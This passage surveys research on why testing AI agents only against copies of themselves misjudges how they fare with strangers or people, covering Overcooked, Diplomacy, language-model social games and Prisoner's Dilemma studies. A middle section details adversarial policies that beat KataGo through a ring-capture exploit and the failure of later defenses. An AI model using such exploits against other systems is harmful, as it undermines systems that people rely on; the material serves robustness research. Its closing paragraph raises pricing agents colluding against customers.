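Hanabi is unusual because players communicate almost entirely through coded hints. Carroll, Shah and colleagues studied more ordinary teamwork in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen, and designed five kitchens with different difficulties. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and a game lasts 400 time steps. In the Cramped Room kitchen, for example, the cooks easily bump into each other, and in Forced Coordination neither can make and serve a soup alone.

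Some agents trained by self-play and others in populations of three. For comparison, the researchers trained another group with a program that imitated human players. They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, split the recordings in half and trained one imitator on each half. One imitator served as the training partner, and the other was a *held-out partner* that the agents played with only in testing.

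The agents that had trained with themselves or their population scored very well with their usual partners and much worse with the held-out imitator. Part of this drop was unavoidable, because the imitator was a weaker cook than another trained agent. To measure this part, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with the held-out imitator, which showed roughly how well any agent could do with that partner. Because of the imitator's limited skill, this pair scored less than two copies did together. It still scored well above the self-play agents paired with the same imitator, who coordinated poorly with it. Agents that had practiced with the first imitator came closer to that pair's score than the self-play agents did.

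Next, 60 people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. Agents that had practiced with an imitator did better than the other two types in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation. The researchers had also excluded games in which people were idle or seemed to be testing the agent's limits. With these games included, the advantage over self-play agents was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

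Carroll and colleagues think the effect was weaker because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents kept taking one route to the serving counter even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to move. The imitator could not learn during a game. A simulated partner that never adapts may therefore make a rigid agent look worse than it would with people, whereas a copy makes it look better.

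Other failures looked like clashes of convention. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually expected everyone to walk in one particular direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents used only the top one. If a person started filling the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for someone to deliver a soup from the top pot, even though nobody was going to.

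### Unfamiliar situations

The agent waiting at the pot may instead have lacked the right experience. Its copy had never used the bottom pot, so the agent had hardly any experience of a kitchen where someone was filling it. Carroll and colleagues considered whether practice with the imitator had helped only because it exposed agents to more varied situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because a planning program that could handle any situation also did much worse with the imitator than with itself. Still, they proposed training one agent on many different kitchens to test the idea.

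Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, give an example in which agents fail with new partners only because they face unfamiliar situations. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. Alice presses any one of several buttons, and a numbered bulb lights up. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob can therefore always guess correctly without the two sharing a convention about which button to press. Yet when ten pairs learned the game separately, agents from different pairs failed together. Each Alice had settled on particular buttons, so each Bob had learned what a few bulbs meant and had no useful experience of the others. A Bob that had trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner.

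In a score matrix, this failure looks exactly like a clash of conventions, but the remedy is different. Bob needs more varied practice if he merely lacks experience. When two agents assign opposite meanings to the same signal, more practice with their own copies won't help, because each copy interprets the signal as its original does.

Gessler and colleagues used this difference to find out why agents fail in Carroll and colleagues' kitchens. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play in each kitchen. Then they trained ten more that did not always begin from the usual starting position. The researchers had let the agents play one another, saved every tenth situation that arose, and started later practice games from these situations. They repeated this ten times during training. An agent could thus practice what to do in a kitchen that two strangers had left in an odd state, but its partner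 in practice was always its own copy. These are the average scores:

| Kitchen | Ordinary training, with own partner | Ordinary training, with another seed | Varied starts, with own partner | Varied starts, with another seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
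| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |

The first two kitchens had almost no gap. In Forced Coordination, varied starts reduced the gap from 61 points to 8, so nearly all of it came from unfamiliar situations. Agents had been failing because their partners moved or timed their actions a little differently, even though their plans were compatible.

Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of situations explains most of the gap in Overcooked. The last two kitchens support this less clearly. Scores with other seeds more than doubled in both, but 42% of the original gap remained in Counter Circuit and 60% in Coordination Ring, the kitchen where agents must choose a direction to walk. The remaining gap could reflect real disagreement or situations that the agents had still not practiced enough. All ten agents also drew their starting situations from a common pool, which may have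 made their habits more similar.

### Kitchens that require an agreement

Since the old kitchens seldom required agents to agree on anything, Gessler and colleagues designed new ones that do. In OvercookedV2 there are several recipes, each cook sees only its immediate surroundings, and the recipe changes at random. In many kitchens only one cook can see which soup to make and has to let the other know. The six test kitchens come in three types:

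- In the *grounded* kitchens, the informed cook can press a button that displays the recipe to its partner, but pressing it costs points.
- In the *test-time* kitchens there is no such button. The cooks learn whether a delivery was correct and must work out a code during the game.
- In the *demo* kitchens, the informed cook can show the recipe only by starting to cook it.

Pressing the button, which carries a penalty, is like choosing the 0.9 lever. Two copies can avoid the penalty by using a private signal, such as an onion on the middle counter, while strangers would do better to press the button. Self-play agents learned such signals, but with unfamiliar partners they stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup.

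The next table also includes programs that language models wrote for these kitchens in the study by Chirra and colleagues. The researchers told the models that the programs would have to work with independently developed partners, but let them test drafts only with copies. Each cell gives the average score with the agent's own partner, then the average with a separately produced agent of the same kind.

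| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play training | Self-play with varied starts | Programs by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 138 / 137 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 152 / 150 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 161 / 155 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 214 / 177 |
| Demo, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 198 / 191 |
| Demo, wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 213 / 211 |

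Varied starts helped a lot in the simple demo kitchen. A large gap remained in the other kitchens, and strangers still scored below zero on average in the grounded and test-time kitchens. More experience of unusual situations can't teach an agent a stranger's conventions, such as what it means to leave an onion on the counter.

Gessler and colleagues also tried methods designed for unfamiliar partners, found that none solved the new kitchens, and concluded that the field needed new algorithms. A year later, GPT-6 Astra's programs nearly closed the gap in five of the six kitchens. The model probably had not memorized solutions, since it could not correctly name any of the six layouts when asked. In both grounded kitchens, its programs scored lower than the self-play agents when paired with copies but far higher when paired with strangers, much like agents that choose the 0.9 lever.

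In the nine-card version of Yokai with perfect memory, agents trained with the self-play method IPPO and programs written by GPT-6 Astra both averaged 7.5 when paired with copies of themselves. With separately produced partners, the IPPO agents averaged 1.6 and the programs 7.3. Neither had practiced with unfamiliar partners, but the language model had instructions to prepare for them and could reject conventions that work only with copies.

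### When the score with copies is accurate

A copy test is a good predictor of scores with separately trained agents when a task has only one or a few obvious best ways to play. Gessler and colleagues think Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages have almost no gap because each seems to offer few high-scoring strategies, so different seeds find similar ones.

These two kitchens also show that such a success may not extend to play with people. In Asymmetric Advantages, Carroll and colleagues' agents ignored the bottom pot and left people waiting. When Gessler and colleagues played Cramped Room with the agents that Carroll's team had published and put plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or picked up the same onion and put it down again. People do things that no well-trained agent would, so an agent may be unprepared for them even if training produces the same strategy from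 every seed.

Copy tests are also accurate when partners have little to agree on, as in Lanctot and colleagues' apple-gathering game. The same seems true of the five competent rule-based programs in Canaan and colleagues' Hanabi study. They averaged 14.6 with their own copies and 14.8 with one another, although they came from several designers. These programs mostly act on a hint's literal meaning, which is the same for every partner. The drawback of this approach is that they score lower with their own copies than the best learning agents do with theirs.

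Self-play can also produce compatible driving agents. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) compared five separately trained agents for pairs of cities such as Boston and Singapore. The agents succeeded about as often with one another as with copies of themselves. Lanes and road layouts presumably settle many choices that the agents would otherwise make arbitrarily. All five agents came from the same training method, so the result doesn't cover another company's cars.

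Varied training can help agents coordinate with strangers even when a task has several good solutions. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran nearly the same experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They first used a small game in which two agents must step onto different green squares. Agents that always practiced on the same map adopted fixed rules, such as "red goes up and blue goes down", and failed with partners that had learned the opposite. Other agents trained by self-play on maps where the squares and starting positions kept changing, which made such rules useless. On a map they had never seen, these agents scored 0.931 with strangers, out of a possible 0.955. Testing them with copies could therefore have overstated their performance with strangers by at most 0.024.

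Jha and colleagues then did the same in Overcooked, with a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. In Carroll and colleagues' five kitchens, broadly trained agents did better with other seeds than agents that had trained in those kitchens did, even though some of the latter had trained with a variety of partners. The researchers worried that all their seeds might simply have learned to walk clockwise, so they also paired agents from different training methods. The broadly trained agents again did well.

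Finally, 80 people played with the agents in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The broadly trained agents had never seen either kitchen, but they scored higher with people than did agents that had practiced there by ordinary self-play or with a population of partners. They scored somewhat lower than agents trained with E3T, a self-play method that makes the practice partner act partly at random. But people rated the broadly trained agents the most adaptable and least frustrating partners, and collided with them least often.

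## Competitive games: weaknesses that copies do not expose

A competing agent does not need its opponent to share its conventions, so practice against copies should prepare it for strangers better in competitive games than in cooperative ones. For one class of games, there is a proof that practice against copies can prepare an agent for strangers.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a *zero-sum* game, the players' payoffs always add up to zero. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. A player who picks each move with probability 1/3 averages zero against any opponent, because each of the opponent's moves is equally likely to win, lose or tie.

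Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a strategy that guarantees a minimum average payoff against any opponent. A pair of strategies is an *equilibrium* if neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose the first player's average payoff in an equilibrium is v. If the second player switches strategies, it cannot raise its own payoff, and because the game is zero-sum, it cannot lower the first player's payoff below v. The first player's equilibrium strategy therefore earns at least v on average against every opponent, including unfamiliar ones. In a balanced game, v is zero. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) credits this guarantee for the success of self-play training in chess, Go and poker. It also notes that self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this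 class, given enough computing power and memory.

The guarantee also removes the problem of the lever game, because separately trained agents do not have to settle on the same equilibrium. If two training runs reach different equilibria, the first player from one run earns at least v and the second player from the other run holds it to at most v, so the result is exactly v.

A copy test cannot show whether an agent has reached an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock ties every round with its copy but loses every round to a program that always plays paper. An agent's *exploitability* is the amount by which the best possible opponent's payoff against it exceeds the value of the game. It is 1 for the program that always plays rock and 0 for a player that mixes all three moves evenly.

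In practice, self-play training only approximates an equilibrium in any large game. Many games also have more than two players or are not zero-sum, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

### Go programs that lose to a weak player

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for a program to compute an equilibrium. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested how exploitable a superhuman program can still be. They chose KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play. They froze a KataGo network and trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary could query the network for its moves in any position but could not read its weights.

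Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained a second adversary, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training had taken. The second adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

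KataGo plays better when it searches more positions before each move. With 4,096 search steps (called visits) per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players, but the second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Human amateurs beat the adversary, which wins against KataGo only by steering the game into positions that KataGo evaluates incorrectly.

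Copies of KataGo presumably almost never attacked such a ring, so the network had little chance to learn that one could be captured. Agents in the cooperative kitchens also failed in situations that their copies never created, but a competitor has a reason to look for such situations. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the newest network at 32 visits. After more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring.

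Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others by training new attackers against each:

| Defense | Games won by a new attacker | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Some self-play games start from known attack positions | 91% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | 81% | 512 |
| A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

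The attacker that won 91% used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The trick worked less well when KataGo searched more, but another attacker, which captures a ring of stones, won 56% of games at 65,536 visits, even against a version of KataGo with more defensive training. After the nine rounds of alternating training, the defender lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had practiced against. The new attacker still beat it, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. So testing the defender only against known attackers would also have been misleading.

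For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, and trained it entirely on its own games. It was still defeated, which suggests that the weakness does not come from convolutional networks. They consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because an agent may explore too little if its only opponent is equally strong and reasons the same way. They did not train a comparable program without self-play, so the weakness could also come from deep learning more generally.

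Professionals and hobbyists had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before the adversary did. A Go expert on the research team learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games, then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert also won a game after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other players used the attack against several other programs, including the closed-source FineArt. An attacker can therefore practice on a public program and use what it learns against one that it cannot inspect.

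### Success among programs and success against people

In the computer game Tron, players steer motorcycles that leave walls behind them, and a player who hits a wall loses. In *Test Against Humans*, Funes studied programs that had evolved for 600 generations by playing only one another. He took the best program from each of ten generations, measured how often it beat a fixed evaluation set, and then had it play people.

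The program from generation 387 won only 46.7% of its games against the evaluation set, but against people it ranked above 80.6% of all rated programs. The program from generation 416 won 75.6% of its games against the evaluation set but ranked above only 40.7% of rated programs against people. One of the ten programs did terribly against both. Among the other nine, the correlation between the two measures was about −0.08, so success against the evaluation set was practically useless for predicting success against people.

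Each of the ten programs had been the best of its generation, and the later ones should have been better if evolution had kept making progress. Instead, after about 100 generations, the population kept changing without becoming stronger. Funes concludes that the programs explored a different range of strategies from the one people use, and that self-play alone measures ability less well than testing with people.

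### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game in which players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. All players write orders for their armies and fleets, then reveal them at the same time. In the *no-press* version, players cannot talk or send messages. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA for this version by self-play, without data from human games.

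DORA was first trained on a two-player, zero-sum variant, France against Austria. It averaged 78% over 26 games, after a statistical correction for luck, against top human players who could practice against it beforehand as much as they liked. But an agent trained specifically to exploit DORA won 90.5% of the time, which shows that DORA was still far from an equilibrium. When DORA searched for additional moves during the game, the exploiter's win rate fell only to 85.8%.

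The guarantee does not hold in the full game, which has seven players, even though their scores always add up to the same total. With two players and a fixed total, one player's loss is the other's gain, so a player that gains nothing by changing its strategy cannot hurt its opponent. With more players, a player can gain nothing from a change and still hurt one opponent while benefiting another.

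Players may also need to coordinate against a common enemy. Suppose A and B attack C, and each chooses the northern or the southern border. If they choose the same border, each gains 1 and C loses 2. If they choose different ones, each loses 1 and C gains 2. The payoffs add up to zero, but A and B are in effect playing the button game. Allies in Diplomacy face similar choices, because a unit's support counts only if it exactly matches the order it supports. They must therefore agree on which of them attacks and which supports.

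To test DORA with agents it had not trained with, the researchers put one agent in a game with six copies of another. If all seven played equally well, each would average one seventh of the total score, or 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier agent, learned from human games and also plans ahead. The human-initialized agent learned first from human games and then improved by self-play.

| One agent | Its six opponents | Score of the one agent |
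|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-initialized agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-initialized agent | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored somewhat below an equal share among the SearchBots, while a lone SearchBot scored almost nothing among DORAs. Lack of skill cannot easily explain these results, because two runs of DORA, trained in the same way with different seeds, also did badly when they played with each other. The researchers conclude that separate runs probably reach different equilibria, each with its own way of cooperating. A test with seven copies could not have revealed this, since seven copies of any agent average 14.3% each.

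Tests with people gave a similar result. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues held a tournament of 200 games, each with one AI agent and six people. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd among the 43 participants who had played at least five games. Another agent, Diplodocus-High, averaged 27% and ranked first. It had also trained by self-play, but with a penalty for moving away from a model of human play:

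average reward − λ × (distance from the human model)

A large λ keeps the agent close to human habits, and a small λ lets it look for stronger moves. During training, players in the same game had different values of λ, so the agent practiced with both human-like and more calculating opponents. The margins of error were too large to show that it was better than the best people, but the scores of 27% and 13% clearly separate two agents that would have scored the same among their copies.

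Games with more than two players do not always have this problem. Self-play has also produced superhuman agents for six-player poker, where players have much less to gain from cooperating.

### Win rates among copies of a language model

Language models learn from human text, so they already share a language and many customs with people and with one another. Their results in competitive games can still change greatly with the opponent, as GPT-5-mini's werewolves showed in *SocialGym* by winning 89% of games against other models and 37% against copies. A simple model explains the difference:

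log-odds that the minority wins = balance of the game + skill of the minority − skill of the majority

Among copies, one model supplies both skills, so the win rate alone cannot separate the three terms.

GPT-5-mini's werewolves did worse against copies because GPT-5-mini is very good at catching werewolves. Its villagers cast 77% of their votes against a werewolf and won 96% of their games against other models. Villagers played by the weakest model, Qwen3-1.7B, cast only 16% of their votes against a werewolf. The 89% also depends on the opponents, since GPT-5-mini was the strongest of the ten models and several of the others were very small. Its werewolves might do much worse against villagers from a current frontier model.

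The problem is even clearer in Resistance, a game in which hidden spies try to sabotage missions. Spies won 33% of the games among copies of GPT-5-mini and 100% of those among copies of Qwen2.5-3B, but the two models are about equally good spies. In games against other models, GPT-5-mini was rated 1076 as a spy and 1296 when playing against spies, while Qwen2.5-3B was rated 1050 and 603. Qwen2.5-3B's perfect record as a spy among copies is therefore mostly a result of how badly it detects spies.

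Sometimes the rules of a game strongly affect who wins. In Chameleon, one player, the chameleon, does not know a secret word and has to hide this from the others. When copies of a model played each other, the chameleon won at least 90% of games for every model tested. It would win roughly three quarters of games if everyone moved at random.

In *SocialGym*, GPT-5-mini read the records of ten Werewolf games among its own copies and wrote itself a strategy guide. With the guide, its werewolves won 67% of games against copies that did not have it, up from 37%. The researchers did not test the guide against other models, so some of the gain may come from tactics that work only on villagers played by GPT-5-mini.

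### Training language models against themselves

Developers can also use self-play to change a language model's weights. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models this way on three competitive conversation games, then tested them against models from OpenAI and Google. In Don't Say It, each player has a secret word and tries to trick the other into saying it. The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model won after different kinds of self-play training. SPIRAL and MARS are earlier methods, and DEPT is the new one. Draws do not count as wins.

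| Training | Against GPT-5.1 | Against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| SPIRAL | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| MARS | 52% | 42% | 28% |
| DEPT | 57% | 55% | 59% |

Practice against copies also improved play against other developers' models. Part of the gain probably came from learning to follow the rules at all, since the untrained model hardly ever won. The better method depended on the opponent. MARS did slightly better than SPIRAL against GPT-5.1 but 19 percentage points worse against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

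Self-play can also stop helping while training seems to go well. When the researchers trained the same Qwen3 model on a negotiation game with earlier methods, its training reward rose and its games became longer, which they took as signs that it was learning the basic mechanics. But its win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite fell, a decline that a developer watching only the games between copies would have missed.

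Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of variety. These methods adjust the model according to R − b, where R is the reward from a game and b is the model's average reward from past games in that role. If the copies play so similarly that every game ends the same way, R − b is zero, and the model gets no signal for improvement even if its strategy is poor.

DEPT checks for stalled training by keeping two running averages of the reward, one that reacts quickly to recent games and one that reacts slowly. If the averages agree and nearly all games end the same way, training has probably stalled. DEPT then raises b for the common outcome and lowers it for rare ones, so that an unusual win counts for more and the model explores other strategies. The model still trains against a copy, but a less predictable one. In all three games, the 4-billion-parameter model had a higher average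 win rate against the outside models when trained with DEPT than with any of the earlier methods.

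## Social dilemmas and bargaining: cooperation that depends on the partner

In a mixed-motive game, an agent's partner may gain by exploiting it or may want a different deal than the agent does. Tests against copies rarely expose either problem. Copies tend to make the same choices, so one seldom exploits the other, and they share a standard of fairness.

### Why copies cooperate more easily

If an agent and its copy each independently cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma with probability p, the copy defects while the agent cooperates with probability p(1 − p). For p = 0.9, the copy exploits the agent in this way in 9% of rounds. A partner that always defects would exploit the same agent in 90% of rounds.

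The score with copies also doesn't distinguish an agent that always cooperates from one that cooperates until its partner defects. Both earn 3 with their copies, but only the second can defend itself against a defector.

Copies' choices can be correlated even if neither copy reasons about its partner. Two copies of a one-line program that always cooperates will match every time. A more complex agent might reason that its partner runs on the same model, faces the same choice and will therefore probably choose as it does. The likely result is then 3 points each if it cooperates and 1 point each if it defects, which is an argument for cooperating. Philosophers disagree about whether the argument is sound, because the agent's choice does not cause its copy's choice, and defecting scores more points whatever the copy does.

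The one-line program and an agent that relies on the argument could have identical records when each plays against copies of itself. The program also cooperates with strangers, but the argument gives the agent no reason to cooperate with a partner it considers unlike itself.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, investigated what explains such a record. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. Reaching the target through equal contributions leaves each player with 20 units. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) units on average, which is 36 at p = 0.1, so the group does better by reaching the target only when p is above 0.5.

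The researchers tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In groups of copies, four of the five contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing had no benefit. The prompt hinted at an equal split. In other runs, the researchers told the models that only their own payoff mattered, and most then contributed less at zero risk. However, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk.

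When the risk is high, then, copies that follow a habit behave like copies that have weighed the danger. Tests with other partners revealed more. When the researchers added scripted players that made every contribution a waste, no model made the choice that was best for itself, which was to contribute nothing. In mixed groups, one model that stopped contributing in the last round often caused the whole group to fail, because six equal shares add up to exactly 120, with nothing to spare.

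### Telling a model that it is playing itself

One way to look for reasoning about copies is to change what an agent knows about its partner while keeping the game the same. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) did this with a *public goods game*. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60% and the players split it equally. A player therefore loses 0.2 points for each point contributed, while the partner gains 0.8.

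In the first two studies, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. Some prompts described the partner as another AI agent. Others gave the partner the player's own name, which was false. The table shows how much the false name changed the average contribution when both players had instructions to favor the common good, or both had instructions to favor themselves:

| Model | Study 1, common good | Study 1, selfish | Study 2, common good | Study 2, selfish |
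|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the first study, models told they were playing against themselves gave less under the cooperative instruction and more under the selfish one. Most of this effect disappeared in the second study, after the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped naming the partner before every round and no longer asked for reasoning. The repeated reminders may have made the models suspicious, since one response from Claude Sonnet 4 complained about seeing the reminder for the seventh time. In each study, only five or six of the nine combinations of instructions produced statistically significant differences.

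In the third study, each group consisted of four real copies of the same model, and the only difference was whether the agents knew this. When they knew, Claude Sonnet 4 agents with the cooperative instruction gave up to 2.5 points more per round, as did selfish Qwen3 agents. Selfish Llama 4 agents gave less, and GPT-4o showed no significant change.

This is weak evidence that the models reasoned about correlated choices. That reasoning should favor cooperation, yet the models sometimes cooperated less when they knew or believed that the partner was a copy. They also seldom mentioned playing themselves when they explained their moves, although some noted that both players had similar abilities. Newer models may reason differently. Because knowing that a partner is a copy can change how an agent behaves, testers should report what the agents knew.

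### One defector among cooperators

Agents can react to a partner's moves even without any information about its identity. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B) play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

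When the researchers asked only for an action, the three larger models cooperated with their copies in every round of every run, while the 8B model did so in about 2% of rounds. The researchers then paired each model with every other model in both seats, running each of the twelve pairings ten times. In the six pairings among larger models, both players cooperated in every round, even when one was a Llama and the other a Qwen. All six pairings that included the 8B model ended in mutual defection. The larger model cooperated in at most a few of the 50 rounds, presumably until it saw its partner defect.

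The larger models' copies never defected, so the copy test could not have shown how these models would respond to defection. Their retaliation also reduces the total payoff. For an even mixture of Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B agents, copy tests predict an average of about 2 points per agent per round, but the results of these pairings imply about 1.5. If the larger model had kept cooperating, the average would have been about 2.25, as in the earlier mixture of fixed cooperators and defectors.

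Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the effect contagious, but they tested only pairs and did not check whether a model that has met a defector later defects against a third agent.

Cooperation also depended on whether the models reasoned first and how their choices were labeled. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, copies of Llama-3-70B defected almost all the time, and the two Qwen models cooperated much less. When "Circle" and "Square" replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models' cooperation with copies fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%. Cooperation between copies of the 8B model rose from 2% to 72%, with large differences between runs, making the least cooperative model the most cooperative. All twelve mixed pairings used the original words. The models are also old and small by current standards, so the results are better evidence that a partner can change a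 model's behavior than of what current models will do.

### Tournaments in which successful agents multiply

In a market or on a platform, agents that do well may become more common, which changes which agents the others meet. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, simulated this with seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Most tournaments began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic programs, an OpenAI model and a Google model. One classic program, *tit for tat*, cooperates first and then repeats its partner's last move. In each of five phases, every agent played every other. Strategies that scored well could then gain copies in the next phase, replacing some that scored badly.

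The researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each round. A high chance leaves little time for retaliation. These are the results for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both started with two agents:

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini's cooperation rate | GPT's cooperation rate | Gemini agents in phase 5 | GPT agents in phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2 | 3 |
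| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 16 | 0 |

In the shortest matches, the GPT agents kept cooperating and were gone by the third phase. A copy test would probably have favored them. If both models had cooperated with copies at the rates in the last row, GPT would have earned about 2.95 points per move and Gemini about 1.07.

The winners ended up in a low-scoring population. The other eight agents in the final phase were copies of a program that defects first and then repeats its partner's last move, so nearly every match must have been mutual defection, worth 1 point per move to each player. The tournament selected the agent that scored best against the opponents it met along the way, and those opponents disappeared as the agent spread.

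A separate tournament brought together four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, a program that tries to infer its opponent's strategy and a program that moves at random. When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, all three language models cooperated in more than 92% of moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini cooperated more than usual because it inferred that its opponents were not simple programs. But the agents saw only the rules and previous moves, so Gemini may have been reciprocating more cooperation from its opponents. The researchers ran each tournament only once, and the models were small by 2025 standards.

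### Cooperative agents with different standards of fairness

Two agents can both be willing to cooperate and still fail to agree on a deal. Suppose that agents from two companies must choose between two plans for a joint project. In each cell, the first number is the first company's payoff:

| | Second agent chooses plan 1 | Second agent chooses plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent chooses plan 1** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
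| **First agent chooses plan 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses these payoffs to show how reasonable standards can conflict. An agent that maximizes the total payoff chooses plan 1, because 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2. An agent that maximizes the worse-off company's payoff chooses plan 2, because 2 is more than 1. An agent that maximizes the product of the two expected payoffs chooses a coin toss between the plans, which gives the companies 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5. Either plan alone gives a product of 4.

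Each agent always agrees with its copy. But an agent that maximizes the total and one that protects the worse-off party choose different plans, and both companies get nothing. In an even mixture of these two types, copy tests predict an average total of 4.5 per meeting. The actual average is 2.25, because half of all meetings pair different types and fail.

The arithmetic resembles that of the button game, but the disagreement is harder to resolve. In the button game, an agent that always presses red loses nothing by switching to blue if its partner presses blue too. Here, the first company gets only 2 if its agent gives in, and 4 if the other side does. If the payoffs were symmetric, such as 3, 2 under one plan and 2, 3 under the other, every standard that treats the parties alike would accept an obvious compromise, a fair coin toss that both can see.

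Stastny and colleagues trained agents to cooperate in four games. In two of them, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, only one outcome counts as cooperation, and separately trained agents usually reached it. The other two were bargaining games with several defensible outcomes. In these, agents did slightly worse with partners they had not trained with if both had the same fairness standard, and much worse if their standards differed.

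In one of the bargaining games, the agents collect coins on a grid. Some coins require both agents to pick them up, and these benefit one agent more than the other. An agent that dislikes inequality therefore expects the disadvantaged player to take an extra coin occasionally. A partner that maximizes the total payoff, and punishes defectors to deter them, sometimes mistook this for cheating and punished an agent that was trying to be fair.

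As a remedy, the researchers gave agents a set of acceptable standards instead of one. When such an agent noticed that its partner was following another standard, it picked again from its own set, and it punished only real defection. In the two-plan game, coordination then failed only when the partners' sets had no standard in common. However, a flexible agent ends up accepting a stubborn partner's terms, so a developer may prefer a stubborn agent. A copy test would not show that stubborn agents can fail to coordinate with partners that insist on different terms, because two stubborn copies insist on the same ones.

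### Pricing algorithms that collude only with familiar rivals

Cooperation between agents can harm other people, as when sellers together keep prices high for their customers. If familiar partners collude more easily than strangers do, testing them together overstates this danger in a mixed market.

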